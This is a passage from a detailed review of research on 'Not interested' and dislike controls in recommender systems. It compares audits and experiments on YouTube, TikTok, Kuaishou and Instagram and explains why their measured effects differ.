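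Outsiders still cannot measure from the code how the live system responds. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Researchers could repeat something like Google's simulation on the small version of the ranking model that X supplied with synthetic data, but the results would describe a model trained on data from invented users.

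### A guarantee on the rate of unwanted items

Training and weighting make unwanted items less likely but don't guarantee an upper limit on them. De Toni and colleagues adapted conformal risk control for recommenders to provide one. The operator chooses a rate α, such as 1%, and the method keeps the expected share of unwanted items in a recommendation list at or below α. An item counts as unwanted if the user flags it. The method works on top of any existing recommender, without retraining.

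It starts with a score for every candidate, which could be the predicted viewing time or the predicted chance that the user will not flag the item. The system drops items that score below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the operator takes past data from n users, for whom it already knows which items they flagged, and works out what share of their lists would have been unwanted at each possible threshold. Call the average share R̂(λ). The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

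n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term is a safety margin, as if one more user had joined the data and flagged everything. It shrinks as the number of users grows. For a target of 1%, an operator with data from 99 users must find a threshold at which none of them would have received an unwanted item. With 999 users, an average of 0.9% unwanted items is enough. The guarantee holds only if new users resemble those in the data and raising the threshold never increases the share of unwanted items.

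Dropping items leaves gaps in the list, and a strict target can empty it. If the recommender gives its highest score to the one item a user would flag, no threshold removes that item and keeps the others. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and did not flag.

They tested the method on past data from 5,657 Kuaishou users, with lists of 20 videos. With suitable replacements, the share of flagged videos stayed at or below every target they set. Ranking quality fell sharply when they only removed videos, and less when they replaced them. To reach zero flagged videos, the method had to remove or replace the entire list.

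The guarantee failed when any unflagged video could return as a replacement, because some users swipe past a video at first and flag it only when it comes back. The guarantee held again when the researchers reused only videos that the user had watched for at least a moment.

That rule assumes that people's tastes stay the same. A woman who watched a weight-loss video to the end last spring, but has since decided she wants no more of them, could be shown the same video again as a safe replacement. The promise also covers only the average across users, so a 1% target would be met even if one user in 100 saw only unwanted recommendations, as long as the other 99 saw none. Because one threshold applies to everybody, people who flag a lot make the filter stricter for people who rarely do. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user who has supplied enough data.

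### Working out why someone disliked a video

All these methods treat a rejection as a fact about an item and, through its vector, about similar items. But similarity may have little to do with the reason for the rejection. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a 36-year-old woman who likes food videos and animals. She rejected a recommended video of an outdoor barbecue because the meat on the grill was rabbit. A system that responded by hiding food videos would remove something she enjoys and might still show her other videos of animals coming to harm.

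Their system, tested on Tencent News in China and published in 2026, uses language models to infer the reason. One model builds a psychological profile from the user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history. Another analyses the video, and a third uses both results to predict whether she will dislike the video and why. The possible reasons include objectionable content, dullness and disturbing images.

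To train and test the system, the researchers collected about 1,000 cases in which users explained their dislike in their own words. The system put 65% of the test cases in the right category, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. Skips were much harder to predict, and the system was right only about 40% of the time when it predicted that someone would abandon a video early. The reasons behind skips are also less certain, because GPT-4o labelled them and people then checked the labels.

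In a live trial, the system removed videos that it predicted users would dislike. Early skips fell from 23.7% to 14.3% of videos, and dislikes from 0.61% to 0.35%. These changes are far larger than Google's. But Chen and colleagues say only that they followed "selected users" for a few days, and don't give the number of users or a margin of error. If the filter was as imprecise in the trial as in the earlier test, it also removed many videos that people would have watched.

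This approach limits a rejection to what the user probably meant to reject, but it requires profiling her more closely, including her patriotism and her tolerance for upsetting news. Someone who objects to personalisation itself would be unlikely to welcome the extra profiling.

### Filtering on the user's side

A user could instead state the reason herself, to software that works for her and not for the platform. Liu, Shao and colleagues built a browser extension for this called DiscomfortFilter, described in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2025). They first interviewed 15 people about "Not interested" buttons. Thirteen found the options too vague, and eleven worried that hiding something temporarily might remove it for good. Twelve were unsure whether the platform did anything with their feedback.

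DiscomfortFilter keeps a list of plain-language rules that the user can switch on and off. A language model checks every recommended item against the active rules and hides any that match. Because people often found it hard to say what they wanted to avoid, the tool also builds a profile of the user's apparent interests. It compares each item she clicks with one beside it that she ignored, then ranks the features that seem to attract her. It shows her this profile in conversation and suggests rules for her to confirm. She can also look through the hidden items and correct mistakes.

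Liu and colleagues gave the tool to 24 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, for a week. It processed an average of 1,093 items per person and hid 124. One participant had searched for family topics, and the site then treated her as interested in quarrels between wives and their mothers-in-law. She banned the subject, found that the tool also hid a novel she liked, and added an exception for fiction. Users cannot express that exception with a "not interested" button.

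All 24 participants preferred the tool to the site's own button, but its accuracy was less impressive. Each participant checked ten hidden items and ten that remained visible. Participants agreed with hiding 72% of the hidden items, and seven people complained that the tool stretched their rules too far. Liu and colleagues also report that it caught 84% of unwanted items, but half the items in that sample were hidden, whereas in normal use the tool hid only about 11%. Participants judged that 32 of the 240 visible items, or 13%, should have been hidden. If that rate held for the roughly 970 items left visible to each person, the tool missed about 129 unwanted items and correctly hid about 89, so it caught around 41%.

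The site's own recommendations also seemed to change. Among rules active for more than five days, the share of items each rule caught declined steadily. Liu and colleagues think this happened because people could no longer click on items the tool had hidden, so the site stopped receiving signs of interest. This is plausible, and the effect would help someone who lingers on unwanted ads without meaning to. But the study had no comparison group, and interest in a topic may fade within a week anyway.

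### Meta's plain-language controls

Meta has since added written requests to its own feeds, where they can influence which posts the system selects instead of hiding posts afterwards. In June 2026 it extended "Your algorithm" to Instagram's main feed, so that users can ask for more or less of a topic, such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor". Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* reports that the app returned an error when the reporter asked for posts from people they followed. The feature accepted only topics, so users could not use it to reject a source, reduce ads or change the feed's overall mix.

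Facebook's version, which Meta announced in October 2026, accepts more than lists of topics. Meta says that pressing "Not interested" may now bring up follow-up questions, which users can answer in their own words. That could help with the rabbit problem, since the woman could write that she minds the rabbit and not the barbecue.

Meta also says that recommendations respond "in real time", within the same session, but its announcement gives no figures for how many unwanted posts disappear or how long a request lasts. The company says the ranking system combines what users write with what Meta already infers from their behaviour, but does not say which takes priority when a user asks for no weight-loss videos and then watches one.

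Engadget's reports describe what the menus accept but do not measure the menus' effect. Engadget's reporter did not yet have Facebook's version when it was announced, and wondered whether it would handle a request for less AI-generated content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said the company is working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content.

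## Audits of YouTube and TikTok with automated accounts

Outsiders cannot change a platform's weights, but they can test its recommendations with a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run scripted, automated accounts on the live platform and record what it recommends. Two such audits, one of YouTube and one of TikTok, tested rejection buttons directly. In both, repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed most of an unwanted topic from the main feed. The TikTok audit also tested what happened when an account went back to watching the topic.

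### Isolating one action

Google's engineers could measure the effect of one dislike by running the same simulated user twice. Nobody can do that with a real person, but researchers can create two accounts with the same age, location and viewing history and press the dislike button on only one. If both accounts run at the same time, a big match or an election affects both feeds alike, so any remaining difference comes from the button or from chance.

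Chance has a large effect on which videos an account receives. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) compared the hashtags on videos shown to two accounts that did exactly the same things. The average overlap was 10%, compared with 35% in a similar audit a few years earlier. An auditor who compared one account that pressed "Not interested" with one that did not would therefore see different feeds even if the button did nothing. For this reason, researchers run several accounts for each action and include some that take no action.

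These audits also depend on the platform recording what the accounts do. Mosnar and colleagues used automated accounts to like videos and follow creators on TikTok's website, then requested the accounts' data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The viewing history was almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people had used only on the website. An auditor using the website could therefore conclude that a control has no effect when TikTok had never recorded its use.

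### YouTube in August 2022

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports an audit that University of Michigan researchers ran over five days in August 2022, so it describes YouTube as it was then. The researchers assigned each of 140 accounts to one of four topics: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left and the American political right. All but one completed the test.

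Each account first watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each. Accounts in six groups then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating one strategy 40 times, with a different strategy for each group. A seventh group only refreshed the homepage. Each group had five accounts per topic. The researchers made five playlists per topic and gave each playlist to one account in every group, so all the groups had watched the same videos on a topic before the rejections began.

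The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video before viewing, after viewing and after the attempted removal. Watching raised the share of alt-right videos on the homepage from 2% to 20%, antitheism from 11% to 37%, the political left from 6% to 28% and the political right from 9% to 29%. Liu, Wu and Resnick avoid the term "filter bubble" because no topic ever filled more than half of the recommendations.

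The next table gives each topic's share of the homepage before and after the attempt to remove it.

| Strategy | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" on a recommended video | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete a video from the watch history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
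| Press "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh the homepage | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

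Each percentage in the table is based on about 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so two percentage points is one video. With so few accounts, a fall is statistically significant only if it is very consistent. Disliking alt-right videos cut their share from 20% to 4%, but this was not significant, even though the smaller fall from 36% to 24% after blocking right-wing channels was. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a significant fall for all four topics.

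For accounts that stopped watching a topic and only refreshed the page, the topic's share of recommendations did not fall. If anything it rose, though not significantly. The fall after "Not interested" was therefore not just the recommender showing less of a topic that the account had stopped watching.

Deleting videos from the watch history worked nearly as well, because forty deletions removed almost everything an account had watched and left YouTube little evidence of its interests. Even so, the strategy failed for antitheism, which still made up 24% of the homepage. Someone with ten years of viewing history would have to find the relevant videos or erase everything.

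None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. The researchers loaded the same video, on the account's own topic, for every check, and they suspect that these recommendations depend more on the video playing than on the account's earlier activity. They point to a 2021 audit in which Tomlein and colleagues did reduce the number of conspiracy videos in this position. That team measured first beside a video promoting a conspiracy theory and later beside one debunking it, so the change of video may explain the reduction. Someone who opens an antitheist video will probably see more of them beside it, whichever buttons they have pressed before. The Michigan audit did not test the recommendations beside videos on other topics.

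### Why blocking channels left the topic in place

"Don't recommend channel" worked as labelled. Among the accounts that used it, at most 2% of the final homepage recommendations came from channels they had blocked, and none did for the two political topics. But videos from other channels kept the same politics on the homepage: left-wing videos still filled 16% of it for accounts that had blocked left-wing channels, and right-wing videos filled 24% for those that had blocked right-wing ones.

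The likely reason is that YouTube had inferred an interest in the topic, not just in particular channels. Before any blocking, after accounts had watched 40 left-wing videos, 26% of their homepage recommendations were left-wing videos from channels they had never watched, and only 2% were from channels they had. In terms of the retrieval models described earlier, the account's vector had moved towards left-wing videos in general. Blocking a channel removes some of the nearby videos but may leave the vector where it is, in which case retrieval fetches the next closest videos.

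The results for alt-right videos were different. Those from new channels made up only 5% of recommendations, compared with 16% for those from channels the accounts had watched. Liu, Wu and Resnick could not tell whether this was because YouTube was recommending less extremist and conspiracy material, as it had promised, or because few such channels were left to recommend.

The label "Not interested" suggests that the button applies to one video, but pressing it also removed videos from channels that the account had never rejected. Blocking the channel therefore suits a viewer who wants to avoid one presenter, and "Not interested" suits one who wants no more videos on a topic. Users may well assume the opposite. In a survey by the same team, people who had used the channel button rated it more effective, on average, than people who had used "Not interested" rated that button. The channel button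 also did better in an experiment that Mozilla ran with real users.

The Michigan accounts stopped soon after their fortieth attempt, and a full run took less than six hours on average. The audit therefore does not show how much effect a rejection still has the next morning, or after the user watches the topic again.

### Copying accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested both the button and what happens when an account resumes watching. The Northeastern University team used TikTok's mobile app, which accounts for about two thirds of the platform's traffic, while most earlier audits had used the website.

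The researchers ran the TikTok app on emulators, programs that imitate an Android phone, and identified each video by intercepting the app's data traffic. They then used ChatGPT to classify whether each video was on the chosen topic, based on its description, hashtags and other text. Its labels matched those of human raters for about 94% to 96% of a test set, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the figures for cooking are probably somewhat too low.

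Two accounts trained separately on cooking would have watched different videos, and TikTok might have profiled them differently before the test began, so Kaplan and colleagues cloned accounts. While one account watched and skipped videos, they recorded the messages its app sent to TikTok. They then altered the messages to look as if they came from a new account and sent them again. TikTok treated the new account as if it had watched and skipped the same videos, although it had played none of them.

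To check the method, the team made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They requested the next 200 recommendations for each clone without reporting any viewing back to TikTok, since even skipping through a feed changes it. The clones received about as much cooking content as the original account and far more than three new accounts.

The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each:

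1. *Training.* An account searched for its topic, watched the first 25 results and then went through 200 videos in its main feed. It watched those on the topic and skipped the rest, which meant leaving each after two seconds at most.
2. *Rejection.* The researchers made four clones of the trained account. Two of them skipped every video. The other two pressed "Not interested" on every video about the topic.
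3. *Resumption.* One account in each pair carried on as before. The other started watching videos on the topic again.

The team ran the sequence five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. With training, cooking and betting each quickly came to fill 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. In untrained accounts, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

### Pressing the button against skipping

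Before the full set of runs, Kaplan and colleagues tried the rejection phase on cooking alone, with two accounts for each behaviour. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. Pressing the button cut the topic by 84% compared with continued watching, close to the 88% in the YouTube audit.

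The button's effect is more impressive than these figures suggest, because the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it. Watching was the strongest signal Mosnar and colleagues found on TikTok, and here one press outweighed it. The statistical test treats the 400 videos in each group as independent, but each recommendation depends partly on how the account responded to earlier ones, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

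The button's advantage over skipping was less reliable across the fifteen main runs. Pressing it left significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping did in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. In the other five runs, skipping did about as well. The button appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

### What happened when accounts resumed watching

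Kaplan and colleagues counted a run as a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching videos on the topic received significantly more of them than its twin, which kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Altogether, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after pressing the button, so pressing the button seems to have a longer-lasting effect. But an account that had pressed "Not interested" on every video about the topic would begin the last phase with few such videos in its feed, which would give it few chances to show renewed interest. The researchers limited the rejection phase to 200 videos partly to keep the topic from disappearing before they could test for a relapse.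 Having few chances could also explain why betting returned least often, since betting videos are rare on TikTok to begin with. With only five runs per topic, the difference between two relapses and one could easily be due to chance.

Every account that stopped rejecting a topic in this experiment also began watching it again. None stopped pressing the button and then skipped the videos or left the app unused for a week. The audit therefore cannot show whether a rejection wears off when a user stops repeating it without watching the topic again.

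Several press accounts give a different impression. *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, from the university's own news service, Northeastern Global News, says that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping" and mentions only further down that these accounts had gone back to watching. Origo's Hungarian report, *A TikTok egyik legfontosabb gombja nem is működik mindig?* (2026), says that rejected videos returned quickly once the accounts stopped using the button, and doesn't mention watching. Kurir's Serbian report, *Raskrinkana jeziva prevara na TikToku*, goes furthest, with a heading that says the algorithm remembers for only a few minutes.

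The paper supports none of this. Kaplan and colleagues measured the return of a topic over 200 videos and give no figure in minutes. After "Not interested", there was no relapse in ten of the fifteen runs, even though the accounts had resumed watching. The misunderstanding is easy to explain, because the abstract describes accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest", and the renewed watching is mentioned only in the body of the paper.

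To settle the question, they could have an account reject a topic, leave the account idle for a week and then request its next 200 recommendations without reporting any viewing, as they did to check the clones.

### Whether watching should cancel a rejection

TikTok is not necessarily wrong to bring back a topic that a user rejected if the user has since watched videos about it. A man who rejects cookery videos in January but watches every recipe video he is shown in March has probably changed his mind, and the accounts in the audit behaved in the same way. A recommender that kept applying his January rejection would make the same mistake as the app that kept suggesting race calendars to the injured runner.

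The same rule is much harder to defend for betting. Someone trying to give up gambling may reject betting tips because he expects to watch them if they appear. If his watching cancels the rejection, the button doesn't work in the situation he wanted it for. Kaplan and colleagues chose the word "relapse" with such cases in mind, to mean a return to something the person had been trying to curb.

Dieting videos raise the same problem. The researchers cite studies in which fitness feeds exposed people to extreme dieting and body-shaming, and others that link such content to a worse body image. A woman who has rejected these videos and then watches one to the end may be acting on the impulse she was trying to guard against. De Toni and colleagues found that users sometimes watched for a long time before rejecting a video, which is another reason not to treat her watching as a change of mind.

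A sensible rule would make a rejection harder to cancel when wrongly cancelling it could do more harm. Watching cookery videos again could gradually bring that topic back, while a rejection of betting or dieting could stand until the user deliberately withdraws it. A football fan who has come to enjoy betting tips would have to spend a minute changing a setting, but a recovering gambler who was wrongly shown them again could lose his savings.

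Platforms would then have to decide which topics are risky, even though the same exercise video can help one person and harm another. But they would not need to identify vulnerable users, because the rule could apply to everyone who had rejected the topic. TikTok could start from its guidelines, which already restrict content about gambling and body image.

The audit does not show how much watching it takes to cancel a rejection. Its accounts watched every video they received on the topic, which is very different from a user lapsing once.

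Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the audit's authors, told Northeastern Global News that a button that does not work as labelled is a "dark pattern", a manipulative design, and breaks the EU's Digital Services Act. Whether that applies here depends on what the label "Not interested" means. It doesn't specify what it covers or for how long, and in most of the audit's runs, pressing the button did reduce the topic more than skipping did.

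### What automated accounts cannot show about people

After another team used more than 300 automated accounts to study TikTok's political recommendations, the company objected that an experiment with fake accounts "does not reflect how people actually use TikTok", according to Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*. The criticism is partly right, though TikTok has an obvious interest in making it.

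The accounts in both audits had a single interest and rejected it more consistently than people do. In *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (2026), a study of people who send each other memes, most participants pressed "Not Interested" only on particular posts or scrolled past. The Michigan accounts could press the button up to 40 times after watching 40 videos, whereas the Kuaishou users described earlier typically pressed it a few times among thousands of views. Both audits therefore probably overstate the effect of an occasional press by a long-standing user.

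In another respect, the audits may understate the effect of rejecting a topic. A person who rejects cookery often takes up something else, such as cycling, and the new interest pushes cookery out of the feed. The automated accounts on TikTok had no new interest to replace the one they rejected.

Some newer audits use language models to make accounts behave more like people. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts and used a model to judge each video from its description and a transcript of its soundtrack. The accounts still responded in only two ways, either watching, liking and bookmarking a video or skipping it. TikTok adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to an interest in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, though not more strongly than to an interest in US politics.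 A button's effect on one topic may therefore not predict its effect on another.

Auditors also cannot see whether a platform is experimenting on their accounts. New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok gave some users a version of Algo Refresh, its tool for resetting the feed, that looked normal but did nothing, and that it compared their behaviour with that of people who had the working version, according to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* reports that the complaint describes three such experiments in 2023, with more than 63,000 placements in the groups given the dummy tool. TikTok broadly denies the allegations and says they misrepresent how the tool works.

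If an auditor's account landed in a group like that, the researcher would record the control as broken without knowing that it worked for most people. According to the complaint, even when Algo Refresh worked, the reset lasted only 200 videos, after which TikTok drew on the user's old history again. One phase of the TikTok audit was also 200 videos long, so researchers who tested Algo Refresh for one phase would see it work and end the test just before the old feed returned.

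Platforms may also treat suspected bots differently from people. TikTok banned five of the accounts that Mosnar and colleagues ran during their audit and fifteen more afterwards. Results also go out of date. The same team found in early 2025 that watching influenced the feed more than following a creator did, the reverse of what earlier audits found. The Tab's *Yes, it's a glitch* (2026) reported that the deal to separate TikTok's American business from its Chinese owner requires retraining the recommender on US data, so the figures from Northeastern may no longer describe what Americans see.

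Platforms can avoid many of these problems by running experiments on their real users. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that Instagram has done so, tracking how many of the interests users suppressed still appear in recommended videos on the same day and later.

An audit with automated accounts can measure how many unwanted videos remain, but not whether users would find that number acceptable. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically significant reduction may still fall short of what users expect. In their first test, cooking videos made up 4.75% of the feed, or nine or ten in every 200. Someone bored with recipes might not notice them, but someone recovering from an eating disorder who saw ten dieting videos every evening would think the button had failed.

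## A randomised experiment with YouTube users

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with real YouTube users by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, whereas in the Michigan audit, which used automated accounts, it removed 88% of a topic from the homepage. Mozilla finished collecting data in June 2022, a few weeks before the audit began, so changes to YouTube probably don't explain the difference.

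Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real YouTube users since. Exame's *YouTube recomenda vídeos que você não quer?* (2026), a Brazilian advice article from November, still relies on Mozilla's study. YouTube's interface has changed, so Mozilla's figures are best read as a description of YouTube in 2022. In October 2026 the company was testing a layout that moves "Dislike" from below the video into a menu, according to *YouTube прячет кнопку «Не нравится» от пользователей* (2026), and a few months earlier it had removed the separate button from Shorts, its short-video feed.

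### One button with five possible effects

Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which randomly assigned them to one of six groups. In five groups, the extension added an identical-looking "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations on YouTube. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, a control group, it sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button, so that the researchers could see how often people used YouTube's own controls.

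People in the control group also rejected videos, so Mozilla used their later recommendations to estimate what YouTube would have shown the other participants if it had received no signal from them.

The experiment ran from 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022 and had 22,722 participants, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. Only 6,147 participants rejected at least one video, and they made 30,314 rejections in total, or about five each. If they were spread evenly across the five groups with a button, each group had about 1,200 of them.

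### What counted as a bad recommendation

Ricks and McCrosky paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar under a written policy, with criteria such as shared subject matter and similar political opinions. In one example from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a participant rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended one from the same channel about the scariest opening scenes.

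Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter classified 44,434 pairs. They judged 22% to be bad and 75% acceptable, and were unsure about the rest. The students weren't the people who had rejected the videos, so their labels measure similarity and don't show whether the participant minded. A football fan might reject a match report because it gave away the score, and under the policy, later football videos could then count as bad recommendations.

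Mozilla used these labels to train a model to classify the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs. For each pair, the model processes the two titles together, then the two descriptions and, where available, the two transcripts. It also checks whether both videos come from the same channel. It combines the results into a probability that the videos are similar. Mozilla puts the model's accuracy at about 93%.

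The model estimated that 2.3% of pairs in the control group were bad. Each new recommendation forms a pair with every earlier rejection, so for someone who had rejected five videos on unrelated subjects, this rate could mean that about one recommendation in nine resembled a video she had rejected.

Such a model can give a reasonable estimate of an overall rate if its errors roughly cancel out. Mozilla acknowledges that the model was not accurate enough to compare the buttons, because the differences between groups were too small. The comparisons therefore use only pairs that the students labelled.

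### How much each button prevented

The table shows the share of bad recommendations in each group and the reduction compared with the control group. The reductions come from Mozilla's *Does this button work?* and the shares from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022). Tubefilter describes the shares as percentages of participants, but they are percentages of labelled pairs.

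| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among labelled pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

These rates are far above 2.3% because the pairs were not a random sample. An early version of the model chose many of them for the students to label, and Mozilla describes the pairs used in the comparison as "high-risk". Ricks and McCrosky warn in a footnote that the rates do not represent all recommendations, but they consider the comparisons between groups valid. If the same reductions applied to every pair, "Not interested" would lower the number of bad pairs from 23 per thousand to about 20, and "Don't recommend channel" to 13.

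The channel button did better at reducing recommendations from the rejected video's channel. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from that channel. Among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%, so the signal removed roughly three quarters of them. A user might reasonably expect it to remove them all. Some participants may have led YouTube to recommend a channel again, perhaps by finding one of its videos through a search and watching it, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

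The same button also reduced recommendations of similar videos from other channels, and did so more than the other three signals. Ricks and McCrosky suggest that people who see less of a channel also click less on that kind of video, which gradually changes YouTube's estimate of their interests. YouTube may also treat rejecting a channel as a more general complaint.

Mozilla illustrates the problem with a participant who rejected a video about what eating cookie dough for lunch did to a grandmother's bones. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, involving gummy vitamins, glow sticks and a litre of soy sauce. The participant's button worked by removing the rejected video from the watch history, which was one of the two more effective signals.

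The pooled results are less discouraging than this example about whether rejections last. Bad recommendations became less common overall over time, and the effect of the buttons did not change significantly across the first week, the first four weeks and the period after that. The experiment therefore gives no clear sign that YouTube's rejections expire, but the effect was small to begin with and could have faded without the researchers being able to detect it.

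### A button that takes one click

Rejecting a recommendation through YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks, while the extra "Stop Recommending" button took one. Participants with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, including any use of YouTube's own controls, compared with about 37 times for those without it.

This difference was not statistically significant, because participants varied enormously in how much feedback they gave. When Mozilla looked only at people who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was clearly significant. This comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on the behaviour being studied. But if the button encourages feedback, the cut-off probably removed more people who gave a lot of feedback from the group that had the button, which would make it look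 less effective than it was. It is therefore plausible that the easier button roughly doubled feedback. The button did not significantly reduce the number of videos people watched.

Doubling the number of rejections would help engineers whose models have too few to learn from. But Mozilla's volunteers may have been unusually willing to give feedback. Even without the extra button, they gave it 37 times per 1,000 videos, whereas more than 95% of the Kuaishou users who gave any negative feedback rejected at most ten per 1,000. This comparison is rough because the two platforms offer different controls. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but people who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations are hardly typical of YouTube's users.

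### YouTube's reply

Elena Hernandez, a YouTube spokesperson, said in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. According to Mezha.Media, which relays a report by The Verge, she explained that "Not interested" removes one video and "Don't recommend channel" stops YouTube from recommending that channel. On her account, many of the recommendations Mozilla counted as bad were not failures, because YouTube never meant the controls to block everything similar to a rejected video.

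The design of the buttons partly supports her view. A user presses "Not interested" on a single video, and the follow-up menu, as YouTube describes it, covers only that video, not its topic. Creator Handbook reports that users still cannot block topics or keywords.

YouTube's help pages suggest that the "Not interested" button does more than remove one video. YouTube states that videos marked "Not interested" help to determine "what to avoid recommending in the future". On the page *Remove recommended content from Home*, it tells users that removing videos can bring them more that match their interests. These are recent versions of the pages, and the wording may have been different in 2022, but Mozilla wrote during its experiment that YouTube was already suggesting the button as a way to control recommendations. The Michigan audit also found a wider effect, as pressing "Not interested" reduced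 videos from channels that the accounts had never rejected.

Hernandez, the spokesperson, described the channel button as a block, but YouTube's help page calls it only "a signal" that the user probably didn't enjoy the channel's content. Mozilla's 0.1% figure is more consistent with the help page.

Her concern about echo chambers has some basis. The alternative Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues built contained fewer posts from political opponents, and Liu, Wu and Resnick warn that people could use YouTube's controls to shut out opposing views. But some of what Mozilla's participants rejected had nothing to do with politics, so letting them refuse it would not narrow their political views. According to Deccan Herald, one person asked YouTube in January not to recommend content like a video of a cow with a discoloured hoof trembling in pain. In March, YouTube recommended "There Was Pressure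 Building in This Hoof", with another graphic image.

In Mozilla's account of the method, Ricks and McCrosky concede to YouTube that one press of a button may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that what a person watches afterwards may justify showing it again. They still expect the buttons to prevent similar recommendations, because YouTube offers users no other way to do this. That standard is reasonable for judging whether users have enough control, but less fair for testing whether "Not interested" works as YouTube designed it.

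### Why the same button scored 11% and 88%

The two studies differed in at least five ways, all of them documented.

| | Mozilla's experiment | Michigan audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Volunteers' own | Automated, after watching 40 videos |
| Rejections | About five per person, on any subject | Up to 40 per account, all on one topic |
| Measure | Share of labelled pairs that were similar | Share of recommendations on the topic |
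| Place | Homepage and sidebar | Homepage for the 88% figure |
| Watching after a rejection | Whatever the person chose | None |

No study has varied these one at a time, so how much each contributes is mostly conjecture. The choice of comparison does not explain the gap, however. Mozilla compared its groups with a control group, while the 88% figure comes from comparing the same accounts before and after they pressed the button. At the end, the topic's average share was 3.5% for those accounts and 34% for accounts that only refreshed the page, a reduction of about 90%.

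*Homepage and sidebar.* In the audit by Liu, Wu and Resnick, using "Not interested" in the sidebar beside a playing video reduced recommendations on the topic by only 9%, which was not a significant change and is very close to Mozilla's 11%. YouTube says that it chooses the next video mainly based on the one that is playing, and fills the homepage mainly from watch history. Location made some difference in both studies, but it cannot account for most of the gap, because Mozilla analysed the two places separately and found the buttons only slightly more effective on the homepage.

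If one press of "Not interested" removes 11% of the unwanted videos and each further press removes 11% of those that remain, 18 presses would remove 88%. The Michigan accounts had up to 40 opportunities to press the button, all on one topic, while Mozilla's participants averaged about five rejections on whatever subjects annoyed them. The same button could therefore produce both figures. This calculation assumes that every press has the same proportional effect, which nobody has tested on YouTube.

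Repetition could also explain why the buttons ranked differently in the two studies. One press of "Don't recommend channel" can remove an entire channel, so it has an advantage when people reject only a few videos. After dozens of presses on a broad topic, the effect of "Not interested" may have built up across the topic, while each press of the channel button still removes only one channel.

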